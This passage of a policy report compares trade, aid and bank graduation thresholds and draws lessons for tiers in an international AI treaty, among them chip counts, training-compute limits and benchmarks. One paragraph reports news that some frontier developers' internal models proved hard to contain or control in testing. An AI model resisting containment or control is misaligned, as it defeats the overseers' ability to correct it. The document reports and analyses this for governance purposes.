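Mongolia should be the next country to lose its preferences, on 1 January 2028 as the law is written. It was in the upper-middle-income group in 2024 and 2025, and no country dropped to a lower group in July 2026, so it has now been there for three years. The Philippines and Sri Lanka, which entered the group in July 2026, would follow in January 2030 if they stay there. The three-year test adds a confirmation period, which the World Bank's own classification lacks.

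Viet Nam, once one of the largest exporters under the scheme, left in 2023 because it had signed a trade agreement with the EU. Kenya will leave for the same reason, on the same day as Indonesia. India finished negotiating its agreement with the EU in February 2026 and will leave the scheme two years after the agreement takes effect. Leaving through a trade agreement is the closest the EU scheme comes to graduation in a treaty, because the country gives up one-sided help and accepts duties, including tariff cuts. In return, it gets market access that the EU can't withdraw just by changing its own law.

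Countries leaving the LDC list will keep duty-free access for slightly less time than before. São Tomé and Príncipe left in December 2024 but keeps its access until January 2029, because under the old law the three years ran from the Commission's decision. Under the new law they run from the exit, but GSP+ also becomes easier to enter. Until now, a country could not join GSP+ if it supplied 9% or more of the scheme's imports of the products covered. Bangladesh, which supplied about a third of all imports under the scheme in 2024, would have failed that test. Under the new law, the only test is whether a country's exports are concentrated in a few kinds of goods. Bangladesh could pass, although a separate safeguard with a 37% limit on clothing might still apply to it.

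### How the EU graduates one group of products

The EU law divides goods into sections, such as clothing or machinery. A standard GSP country loses its preference for a section when it supplies more than a set share of what the EU imports in that section from all countries in the scheme, averaged over three years. The Council of the EU's text gives the new limits:

- 47% for most sections
- 37% for textiles and for clothing
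- 17.5% for live plants, for oils and fats, and for minerals

The EU lowered the general limit from 57% to create more opportunities for other countries in the scheme, particularly the LDCs, according to the news site EUbusiness. Every three years the Commission reviews which preferences to suspend and which to restore. The rule doesn't apply to countries in GSP+ or Everything But Arms, because the EU considers their exports too narrow and vulnerable.

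Suppose the EU imports an average of €10 billion of machinery a year from countries in the scheme, €5 billion of it from India. India's share is 50%, which is below the old limit but above the new one. If another country that supplied €2 billion then leaves the scheme, the total falls to €8 billion and India's share rises to 62.5%, even though its sales haven't changed.

Viet Nam's exit from the scheme probably pushed India's actual machinery exports over the EU's limit in this way. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2021)579* (2021) reproduces a Commission estimate that listed machinery among the sections in which India would lose its preferences if the EU lowered its limits. India lost its machinery preferences in January 2023 anyway, under the old limits. Viet Nam left the scheme on the same day because of a trade agreement, and the calculation excludes countries that leave for that reason,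 which would have raised India's share.

Losing the preference would cost importers about €76 million a year, according to the same estimate. The EU was importing about €5.1 billion of Indian machinery a year, and €2.6 billion of it entered at the preferential rate. That rate saved importers an average of 2.9%, or €2,900 on a shipment worth €100,000. The section covers products as different as boilers, pumps and microwave ovens, so a small Indian firm can lose its preference because of what much larger firms in other industries sell.

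A limit based on market share also applies regardless of the market's size. India lost its preference for railway equipment too, although the EU had been importing only €12 million of it a year at the preferential rate and the duty at stake was about €213,000.

A share of this kind would be a poor criterion for an AI treaty. If the treaty measured each state's share of the lighter tier's computing power, a smaller state's share would rise when a large state graduated, and could cross the threshold even if the smaller state had added no chips. The EU law allows the Commission to adjust the limits when countries leave, but doesn't require it to.

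The current list, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1909* (2025), suspends preferences for 12 Indian product sections, including iron and steel, plastics and textiles. It also suspends them for four Indonesian sections and one Kenyan section, live plants and flowers. The list took effect in January 2026 but is based on trade figures from 2021 to 2023, so even the newest data were two years old.

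According to Isidoro Maroto, who writes for a customs training company, the new Indian sections on the EU's graduation list were minerals, rubber and vehicles. Vehicles had regained their preference only in 2023. Unlike the UN's list of least developed countries, the EU scheme uses the same limit for withdrawing and restoring preferences, which makes such reversals more likely. Averaging over three years reduces the effect of a single unusual year, but it doesn't help an industry that stays close to the limit.

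More of India's trade will graduate when the lower limits apply. An official quoted by New Kerala, an Indian news site, expected another €1.66 billion to graduate, out of €12.9 billion that qualified in 2023. But the product rule may soon cover little trade. India and Indonesia accounted for almost all of the roughly €17 billion that the EU imported under standard GSP in 2024. Indonesia leaves standard GSP in January 2027, and India will leave once its trade agreement has been in effect for two years.

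### The American scheme

The United States created its own GSP in 1974 and opened it to about 120 developing countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)*. Its "competitive need limits" apply to individual products rather than broad sections. A country loses duty-free treatment for a product if, in a calendar year, it supplies at least half of all American imports of that product or sells more than a fixed amount ($195 million in 2020). The exclusion takes effect by the following November.

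The American procedure is much faster than the EU's, though one unusual year can trigger it. The American share is more stable in one respect. It is measured against imports from all countries, so a country's share doesn't jump when another leaves the scheme. The president can waive the limits in some cases, and they don't apply to LDCs or to African countries in a separate preference programme.

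A country must leave the American scheme altogether once the president determines that it is high-income by the World Bank's measure, but it keeps its preferences until 1 January of the second year after that determination. The president can also remove a country for other reasons. In 2019 President Trump removed Turkey because it had developed enough, and India because it didn't give American firms enough access to its market. India lost all its American preferences at once in a trade dispute, while the EU was still removing its own preferences for India section by section.

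Congress let the US Generalized System of Preferences (GSP) expire on 31 December 2020. In *Support for GSP Highlighted in Hearing but Prospects for Renewal Still Uncertain*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg blames disagreements over whether and how much to reform it. Countries in the separate US programme for Africa kept duty-free access for the products GSP had covered, until that programme lapsed in September 2025, according to the firm's *Tariff Preferences Under Africa and Haiti Programs Expire*. Congress revived the African programme in early 2026. In USTR's *Statement from Ambassador Jamieson Greer*, Greer welcomed the renewal and promised to work with Congress on changes over the following year. The law gives African countries their GSP benefits only until 31 December 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *§2466b Termination of Benefits for Sub-saharan African Countries*.

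The expiry in 2020 took preferences away from very poor countries, such as Cambodia, along with much richer ones. An importer that can end a benefit without anyone's consent can also end it for reasons unrelated to development, so governments and factory owners find it hard to plan around the benefit.

### What happened to trade

Graduation reduces the amount of trade that gets a preference. EU imports from India that qualified for preferences fell from €22 billion in 2022 to less than €15 billion in 2023, after four product sections graduated, according to GSP Hub's *India*, a page on an information site about the EU scheme. But India could still sell the same goods at the normal tariff, and there is no sign of a collapse in the EU's total imports from India, which were about €62 billion in both 2023 and 2025. The total could still hide losses in the graduated sections, since it also includes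 fuels and other goods whose prices swing widely.

In the Commission's 2021 estimate, the preferences that countries stood to lose under lower limits were worth an average of 3.6% of the value of the goods, so a large effect from losing them would be surprising. Bangladesh's exports, which are mostly clothing, would face tariffs averaging 11.7% without preferences. Graduation from the EU scheme is therefore a much greater threat to Bangladesh's factories than losing the machinery preference was to India's.

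There is little evidence that poorer countries gained the trade that graduates lost. The European Commission reports that machinery fell from second to eighth place among the product sections imported under the scheme between 2022 and 2024. If poorer members had taken over India's and Viet Nam's sales, machinery should have stayed near the top. More likely, the EU kept buying from India at the full tariff and from Viet Nam under its trade agreement.

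The four countries whose use of preferences grew fastest over those two years were all in Everything But Arms, but the gains were small. Benin's use grew fastest, from €5.1 million to €11.7 million, while Eritrea's, in fourth place, grew only 8%. Prices were unusually high in 2022, which makes later growth look weaker than it was. Even so, removing a strong exporter does little for a country that doesn't make the product. Removing one might help more in clothing, which many poor countries make, but India has kept its preference there.

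### Why importers can automate graduation

An importer can graduate a country without its agreement, and that country has no treaty to leave in protest. The importer also collects the trade figures itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a government to report or complain, as the WTO does under its export-share rule for subsidies. The EU's income test instead uses World Bank figures, which neither the EU nor the country concerned sets.

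The importing country also has domestic firms that want the rule enforced. When the EU restores a tariff, European firms that make the same goods benefit at once, and they notice if the Commission fails to restore one that is due. By contrast, no government had much to gain by objecting when Bangladesh asked to stay on the LDC list.

The new EU law withdraws preferences fastest where this pressure is strong. Normal tariffs on certain rice products will return immediately if imports from Cambodia rise more than 45% above their ten-year average, which for 2027 means about 313,000 tonnes. A limit on preferential imports will follow the next year. The trigger exists to protect European rice producers and does not depend on the development of Cambodia, which is an LDC.

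Even importers have trouble changing the rules, though each needs only its own legislature to agree. The EU had applied its threshold automatically for years, but lowering it from 57% to 47% took almost five years, from the Commission's proposal in September 2021 to adoption in June 2026. Congress has found it even harder to agree. Even the EU's pace would be far too slow for a threshold based on training compute.

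The most useful feature of these schemes is that a country can graduate in one field and keep lighter terms in another. The EU withdrew preferences from 12 sections of Indian goods without deciding whether India was still a developing country, the kind of question that has blocked governments in the ozone and trade regimes. Each loss was small enough that India had little reason to turn it into a dispute about status. The method requires fields that can be told apart. Customs officers can do this easily because every product has a code, but it would be harder to separate fields for AI models that can do many kinds of work.

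The members of an AI treaty could automate graduation in much the same way for benefits they control, such as exports of advanced chips. If a state crossed the threshold and refused inspectors, its suppliers would not need a vote or its consent to stop selling it chips. But they could not make it open its data centres, and the threat of losing imports would be weak against a state that already had enough chips or could make its own.

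## Do states understate their development to keep easier terms?

Most graduation rules depend at least partly on figures that governments supply about themselves, though the EU can run much of its preference scheme on its own customs records. A government has a motive to underreport whenever its country would lose more by crossing a threshold than it gained from the growth that took it there. Economists have looked for signs of this in income statistics, but the best evidence of understatement is limited to early figures from countries that depend heavily on aid. There is stronger evidence that authoritarian governments exaggerate their growth.

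### What crossing a threshold costs

Suppose a country has an income of $1,350 per person, just below IDA's current cut-off of $1,365, and receives aid worth 9% of that income, or about $120 per person. If it grows by 3% in a year, it gains about $40 per person and passes the cut-off. If donors then cut its aid by 59%, it loses about $70 per person. A second year of growth would make up the difference, so the government has little reason to slow the economy. But it would lose almost nothing by reporting a lower income, and would keep both the growth and the aid.

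The 9% and the 59% come from research on 35 countries that rose past the cut-off between 1987 and 2010. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) estimated how aid changed after a country crossed, allowing for income, population and worldwide trends. IDA's aid fell by 92% relative to national income, but IDA had supplied only about a tenth of these countries' aid, so most of the loss came from other donors. Some regional development banks use the same cut-off, and other donors often take crossing it as a sign that a country needs less help. *Interactions among donors' aid allocations* (Knack, Xu and Zou, 2014) found that other donors responded to the cut-off itself and not to how much IDA was paying. A country can therefore lose a lot of aid long before it graduates from IDA.

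The 59% depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. Without them, aid averaged 8.5% of national income up to the crossing and 7.4% afterward.

Galiani and colleagues then used the cut-off to study whether aid makes countries grow. This is usually hard to tell, because growth affects how much aid a country gets, and other things, such as war, affect both. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and nothing else about an economy should change at exactly that income, so if growth changes after a country loses aid, the loss is probably the cause. They estimate that losing aid worth 1% of national income lowers annual growth by about 0.35 percentage points. Crossing the cut-off lowered growth by around 2.4 points a few years later, a large effect given that growth in the sample averaged 2.9%.

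A lucky boom could produce the same pattern, because a country might cross the cut-off during the boom and slow down when it ended, whatever happened to its aid. To check, the researchers used the incomes of other developing countries to predict when each country would have crossed, so that its own luck could not affect the date. The estimate stayed much the same, although the predicted period was wrong for 10 of the 35 countries. The results cover only short-run effects in countries that had grown enough to cross, and those countries may have used aid unusually well.

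The countries also grew faster on average after crossing than before, because the later years were good for developing countries. The 2.4 points are a loss compared with the growth they would otherwise have had, so a finance minister looking only at growth rates might never notice it. Governments would be more likely to notice the missing aid.

### Looking for incomes just below the cut-off

If many governments understated their incomes, a chart of reported incomes would show too many countries just below the cut-off and too few just above it. Galiani and colleagues grouped every yearly figure for countries ever eligible for IDA in the period by its distance from the cut-off, in steps of $100, and found no such pattern. A formal test also found no significant break at the cut-off. Knack and colleagues had reported the same result two years earlier, but all three also worked on the later paper,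 so the two papers are hardly independent evidence.

A government would also find it hard to manipulate the figures precisely. World Bank staff often adjust the national accounts they receive, and a government can't perfectly predict those adjustments, the exchange rate, the population estimate or next year's cut-off. Staying below the cut-off matters less because IDA also weighs creditworthiness.

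Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017), in *Does it pay to be poor?*, reached a different result by using older copies of the data. Governments and the World Bank often revise income figures years later, so a figure downloaded today may differ from the one donors saw at the time. They compared the downloadable figures with those in back issues of the printed *World Bank Atlas*, which had been revised far less. They found patterns around the IDA cut-off that fit deliberate underreporting only in the printed figures, and only among countries that depended on aid.

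This probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Galiani and colleagues downloaded their data in August 2012, after most of it had been open to revision for years. They also tested all the countries together, which could hide a pattern limited to the most aid-dependent ones. Their result shows that understatement doesn't persist in the revised data, but it is weak evidence about the figures donors used when making their decisions.

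The World Bank warned in 2026 that its latest figures may change as countries publish final estimates. A government whose first figure is too low could get cheap loans for some years before better data reveal the mistake, and a correction then is little help to a lender that has already lent the money.

The evidence of underreporting is fragile. Kerner and colleagues report that their result is somewhat sensitive to leaving out single countries, so a few governments may account for much of it. It is also impossible to tell from the pattern who lowered the figures, or whether anyone did so deliberately. A figure that benefits a country can be honest, as with the corrected ozone data that moved Jordan and Bahrain into the lighter tier. Poor countries' statistics often miss parts of the economy, and new surveys are expensive. A government that benefits from an outdated estimate can keep it without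 falsifying anything, by putting off paying for a better one.

### Governments that exaggerate their growth

Governments can't easily influence satellite images, so the images can be used to check official growth figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared those figures with changes in the brightness of night-time lights. Lights tend to get brighter as an economy grows, in democracies and autocracies alike. If autocracies report faster growth than democracies for the same increase in light, their governments may be overstating growth.

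Martinez found that autocracies overstated annual growth by about 35%, using data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. True growth of 2% would therefore be reported as 2.7%, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?* After ten years at those rates, the official economy would be about 7% larger than the real one, and a country whose tier depended on its reported income would graduate early.

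Night-time lights are an imperfect measure of economic growth, because an economy can grow through banking or software without getting much brighter. Martinez controlled for differences in economic structure and level of development, and the gap remained. But the gap is an average over many countries and years, so it can't show that a particular government lied in a particular year.

The pattern around aid is more relevant to graduation. Martinez found more exaggeration where governments had more to gain from it, including after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid. Governments that want cheap loans may therefore exaggerate less while they qualify for them. This is compatible with the evidence from the old printed figures even if no government reported less than the truth, because an autocracy that merely stopped exaggerating could appear to be underreporting.

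Martinez also found that the inflated numbers were in parts of GDP that outsiders can't check, mainly public investment and government consumption. In an interview with the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, he said that autocratic governments avoid inflating trade figures, which other countries can compare with their own.

### Why a state might want to look richer

Prestige is the most obvious reason for a state to want to look more developed. Leaders take credit for growth, and officials who report bad news can suffer for it. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because the results were unwelcome, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. A state can also benefit financially from looking richer, because credit-rating agencies treat higher income per person as a sign that a country can repay its debts, and foreign companies want growing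 markets.

Some governments have published figures that weakened their claim to cheap loans. In November 2010 Ghana's statisticians updated their methods and raised their estimate of the economy's size by about 60%, which put the country above the World Bank's low-income line. Ghana had also objected in 1994 to joining the UN's list of least developed countries, so its governments have sometimes preferred being classed as more developed to getting more help.

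Argentina has had incentives both to overstate its growth and to understate it. The government was already notorious for publishing inflation figures that were too low, which made growth look better. But it had also issued securities that paid investors extra if growth in 2013 exceeded roughly 3.2%. An early official indicator put that year's growth at 4.9%. In March 2014, using a new base year, the government announced growth of 3.0% and didn't pay. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered it to pay investors about €1.3 billion, ruling that it had not properly adjusted the payment formula for the new base year. The ruling didn't depend on the growth figure being false. Even so, a contract or treaty that sets a threshold should specify what happens when a party changes its method of measurement.

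### Banks that shrink at the end of the year

Regulators have a clearer view of large banks than donors have of poor countries, and the banks' behaviour around thresholds is easier to see. Since the financial crisis of 2008, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has scored the largest ones on how much damage their failure would do. The score reflects a bank's size, its links to other banks, its business abroad and similar measures. A score of 230 means, roughly, that the bank accounts for 2.3% of such activity in a worldwide sample. Banks with higher scores must fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, which they consider expensive:

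| Score | Extra capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| 130–229 | 1.0% |
| 230–329 | 1.5% |
| 330–429 | 2.0% |
| 430–529 | 2.5% |
| 530–629 | 3.5% |

The standard bases most of a bank's score on its books at the end of its financial year. A bank with a score of 235 for most of the year could cut back in December, end the year at 225 and need 1% extra capital instead of 1.5%. With $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, the bank would need $2.5 billion less capital.

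Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019) found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* that systemically important banks reduce a range of activities at year-end. The effect was stronger for banks with more to gain and for those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. The banks broke no rule and reported their positions accurately, but their 31 December figures gave regulators a misleading picture of the year as a whole.

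Research on a related rule, for reporting bank leverage, gives an idea of the amounts involved. Using confidential data, *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market* (Munyan 2015) found that foreign banks withdrew an average of $170 billion at the end of every quarter from one large American market for repos, which are short-term loans backed by securities. This was about a tenth of that market. Many of these banks, particularly European ones, reported their leverage as of that date. American banks had to report daily averages, and the pattern was much weaker among them.

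Averages work because a bank has to cut back for much longer to lower them. To lower a yearly average by 5%, a bank would have to halve its activity for about 37 days, whereas it could halve a year-end figure by cutting back for one day. The Basel Committee proposed in March 2024 that banks report yearly averages for most of the measures in the score. The year before, the US Federal Reserve proposed replacing the steps of 0.5 percentage points in its own capital surcharge with steps of 0.1, so that a bank near a boundary would gain less by dropping below it. Knack and colleagues made a similar recommendation for aid, arguing for an even more gradual exit from IDA.

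National income is less exposed to this problem than a bank's balance sheet because it covers a whole year, and some graduation rules require two or three years of it. A treaty that counted AI training under way on one date would be much more exposed. A state could train a powerful model in the spring and have nothing running when the inspectors counted in December. Owning chips is harder to interrupt than using them, but a state could still transfer its chips for a few weeks if the rule is based only on who holds them on a certain day.

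### China near the high-income line

China's income was $14,230 per person in 2025, $145, or 1%, below the World Bank's high-income threshold. China will cross the threshold in July 2027 if the threshold rises by another 3% or so and China's income in dollars grows by about 4.2% in 2026. Its economy grew by 4.5% in the year to the third quarter, according to Marketplace's *China, the world's second largest economy, considers itself "developing." Why?* (2026). That rate excludes inflation and exchange-rate movements, either of which could determine whether China crosses the threshold.

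China's state media have publicised the figure, although a government anxious to stay below the line might be expected to play it down. In People's Daily Online's *收入跃升背后* (2026), an official at a centre under the state planning commission called reaching high income a major milestone in China's development. *A road out of middle-income trap* (2026), an opinion piece in the state-owned China Daily, treated high income as a goal that only 34 middle-income economies had reached since 1990. The only doubt it raised was whether China could avoid stagnating on the way.

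The same media reject the conclusion that China would then be a developed country. Xinhua's *Entrevista* (2026), published in Spanish in July, quoted an Argentine academic who said that high income is only one economic indicator and development is much broader. In October, People's Daily Online's *The 'developed country' label is actually a trap* (2026), an editorial from the party newspaper Global Times, accused the Wall Street Journal of confusing high income with development in order to press China into heavier international duties. The editorial seems to respond to the article that Hindustan Times ran as *Why China Doesn’t Want to Join the Ranks of the World’s Developed Countries*. It said that people who want to apply the label seek China's "exclusion" from the Global South rather than its "graduation".

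Part of this argument is sound, because the World Bank's line measures only income and China has wide gaps between its cities and its countryside. The editorial notes that Chile, Uruguay, Panama and Costa Rica have crossed the line, yet most people don't call them developed. But it gives no level of income, public services or technology at which China would accept the label "developed". It says that China "will always be a member of the developing world", which makes the status permanent and the evidence about incomes irrelevant. Yeling Tan, a professor at Oxford interviewed by Marketplace, traces this identity to Mao Zedong, who in 1974 divided countries into three worlds and put China in the third.

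China has little to gain from a false income figure. Crossing the income line won't by itself change its position at the WTO, under the Montreal Protocol or in the climate convention, and its World Bank loans are already due to end. A state in this position can publish an accurate number, take credit for it at home and still deny that any duty follows. Drafters who worry about falsified data should worry at least as much about treaty text that leaves room to dispute whether the number triggers a duty.

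### Hiding and exaggerating AI capability

In an AI treaty, the motive to understate could be much stronger than in lending. A country that crosses IDA's cut-off loses money, but a state that moved into a tier with inspections might have to show foreigners its data centres, security weaknesses and perhaps some of its military work. That information would stay exposed even if the state later returned to the lighter tier.

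Such a state might leave chips undeclared, especially those in military or intelligence facilities. It might also leave out work its companies do abroad, where they can rent computing power or train models through a subsidiary. Each government could then plausibly think the other should report that work.

Unreleased models may be the largest omission, and they can go unreported without anyone lying. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

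If a treaty sorted states by the models their companies had released, the United States would therefore look less capable than it is, and the gap would widen as its companies became more cautious about releasing models. A government might not know how large the gap was. National statisticians can estimate income by surveying thousands of firms, but only a few people inside one company may know what its best model can do. Even an honest declaration could be badly wrong unless the government's own law required companies to report their internal models.

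Income figures also tend to become more accurate as statisticians collect more data, and such revisions removed the early signs of underreporting from the World Bank's record. No similar process would automatically correct the record for an undeclared AI model, and its developer would have little reason to mention it after a newer model had replaced it.

States also have reasons to exaggerate their development. A reputation for advanced AI attracts investors and engineers, impresses voters and may discourage an attack. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that the Soviet Union was turning out long-range missiles like sausages. By the autumn of 1961 American satellite photographs showed that it had very few, but fear of a "missile gap" had already helped to justify a large American build-up. A false claim about AI could push a rival to speed up its own work in the same way.

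Whether states understate or exaggerate their capability would depend partly on what the upper tier offers. They would tend to understate it to avoid inspections, but some might exaggerate it to gain privileges such as a larger say in decisions. A state might well do both, boasting to investors while telling the treaty's inspectors that its work was modest. The inspectors could then ask it to explain the difference, and a state that expected this would have some reason to boast less.

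Martinez's finding about trade statistics suggests that false declarations would be most likely when a state trains a model at home on chips made at home, because no seller abroad has a record of the chips. Advanced chips usually cross a border, and others can compare the seller's record of the sale with the buyer's declaration. If a treaty relied on sellers' records, those records would no longer cover the states best able to evade it as more states learned to make their own chips.

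## What could an AI graduation rule measure?

An AI treaty could sort states by how many chips they have, by the computing power used to train their largest model, or by what their models can do. Chips and computing power are only indirect evidence of danger, but outsiders can observe or estimate them early, with little help from the state. This is useful because a graduation rule has to measure states in the lighter tier, which may not have admitted any inspectors yet. Tests of the models measure danger more directly, but they require access to the models.

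| Criterion | Who can measure it | When | What people would dispute | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | Chip sellers, customs offices, power companies | Before training | Who owns them and how to compare types | What the chips are used for |
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can estimate | Before or during training | Which work counts as training | Better methods, downloaded models |
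| Perplexity | The developer, or auditors working inside it | During training | The text, the units, possible cheating | Everything learned after the first stage of training |
| Benchmark scores | Anyone who can use the model | Days after training | Which tests to include | Unreleased models |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Specialists with deep access | Weeks after training | Whether testers saw the model's best work | Dangers nobody thought to test |

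### Counting chips

Advanced AI chips come from few suppliers, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, usually in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. A treaty body could therefore use sales records, power connections and satellite images to estimate how many chips a state has before it trains a model.

The count needs a common unit, because a state could multiply its computing power by replacing old chips with the same number of new ones. American export rules use "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores about 15,800.

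A chip count also gives a rough idea of what a state could train. An H100 performs around 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a real training run, so 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10^19. At that rate, they would need about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's AI law.

A state can use the same chips to train a frontier model, answer chatbot users' questions or forecast the weather. A rule that counts chips would therefore move some states to heavier obligations even though they have no plans to train anything dangerous. Whether that is a mistake depends on the duty. A chip register or an inspection agreement has to exist before training starts, so it makes sense to base it on what a state could do. But a duty to test models for dangerous abilities makes sense only when there is a model to test.

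### The American tiers for AI chips

The United States briefly sorted almost every country into tiers for AI chip exports. The Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, in its last days in January 2025.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, Britain and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
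| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes | Almost none |

The rule rationed chips, and the department chose its top tier by judging whether a country would stop chips from being diverted to American adversaries and whether it shared American security interests. The number of chips a country had didn't determine its tier. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members ended up in the middle tier, and Poland, a NATO ally, objected.

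A middle-tier country could have moved up only if the department had added it to the list of partners. The rule contained no score or date that would have entitled a country to move. A government could have doubled its allocation to about 100,000 chips, without changing tier, by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls. A company based in a middle-tier country could also have applied for approved status, which would have let it buy up to about 320,000 chips over two years. These provisions resemble the gap and blend stages in IDA, since a country could have received some of the benefits of the next tier without formally moving up.

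On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, partly because, it said, the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. No country ever changed tier, so we can't tell how well the rule's upward path would have worked. The rule does show that governments resent a low tier even when, as in the NPT, the upper tier is a privilege. If a treaty based its tiers on a chip count, a country like Poland could at least check the number that determined its tier.

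### Training compute and the thresholds that already exist

A model's training compute is roughly six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. When a developer publishes neither number, outsiders have to estimate compute from the developer's chips and the length of the training run, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two. The developer has to plan how much compute it will use before training starts, so a government can require advance notice, which it couldn't do if the rule relied on testing finished models.

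Lawmakers have used training compute for the same reasons:

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the federal government | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | The EU presumes "systemic risk"; the developer must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
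| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning | The developer publishes safety information and reports incidents, with more duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The state legislature |

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to be above it, at an estimated 2 × 10^25. By mid-2025 more than 30 models had probably crossed it, and many of them were well behind the frontier.

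Meanwhile, developers learned to build equally capable models with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. By its published figures, V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet it scored higher than the original GPT-4 on most common tests. The research group Epoch AI calls such gains "software efficiency" and separates them statistically from the effect of more compute.

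A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too strict and too lax. It covers more and more models that are ordinary for their time, while models as capable as the ones that first worried lawmakers fall below it. Raising the threshold would fix the first problem but worsen the second. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether to raise it to supervise whoever is at the frontier, or lower it to supervise whoever can build something as dangerous as a given model.

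The EU law has two ways of dealing with this. First, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to be unusually risky. The company has two weeks to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, or will, and can argue that the model isn't unusually risky. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, including after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Second, the Commission is supposed to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The EU took almost five years to lower the market-share threshold in its trade preference scheme. But the AI law sets no date by which the Commission must review the threshold, so an outdated one could stay in place.

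The EU has only recently gained the means to enforce these rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU also amended the act in 2026, mainly for other reasons. The amendments addressed problems such as missing technical standards, and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (European Parliament, 2025, *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026).

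The American threshold had little time to become outdated. No known model had reached 10^26 FLOP when President Biden signed the order in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, about a month before xAI released Grok 3, probably the first model to cross the threshold. In September 2026 his administration took a voluntary approach instead, and six AI companies signed an accord with him on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

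California's law requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department can't change the threshold on its own, so an outdated one would remain in force until the legislature acted.

The diffusion rule's controls on exporting model weights had a more automatic mechanism. They covered closed models above 10^26 FLOP but exempted any less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the exemption would have widened as open models improved, without a vote. This makes sense for an export control, because guarding a model is pointless when a better one is free to download. An AI treaty shouldn't copy the exemption without thinking, because the release of a dangerous open model would then excuse states from their duties just when more of them could misuse it.

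### Benchmark scores

Measuring what models can do avoids the problem of software efficiency. Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, and anyone who can use a model can run most of them within days. Their weakness is that they become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the exam appeared in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. If a treaty had set its threshold at 90% in 2020, the test would have been demanding for some years, but then nearly every serious developer would have passed it and the treaty would have had no way to distinguish between them.

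Combining many benchmarks into one index lets new, harder tests replace old ones. Epoch AI maintains such an index, and the top score on it grew almost twice as fast over a recent two-year period as over the previous two years, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index is a good way to follow the field, but it is too imprecise to settle a close case. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, has a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a treaty set its threshold at 155, the state concerned and its critics could both cite this score, because the interval extends above and below the threshold.

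The choice of tests can also change the result. Anthropic adapted the index for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Anthropic's scores are therefore not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation. Governments would argue over which tests to include in an official index, much as they argued over whether to measure farm incomes in dollars or as ratios. A treaty body could at least fix the method in advance and change it only at scheduled revisions.

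### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity, which comes between compute and benchmarks, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

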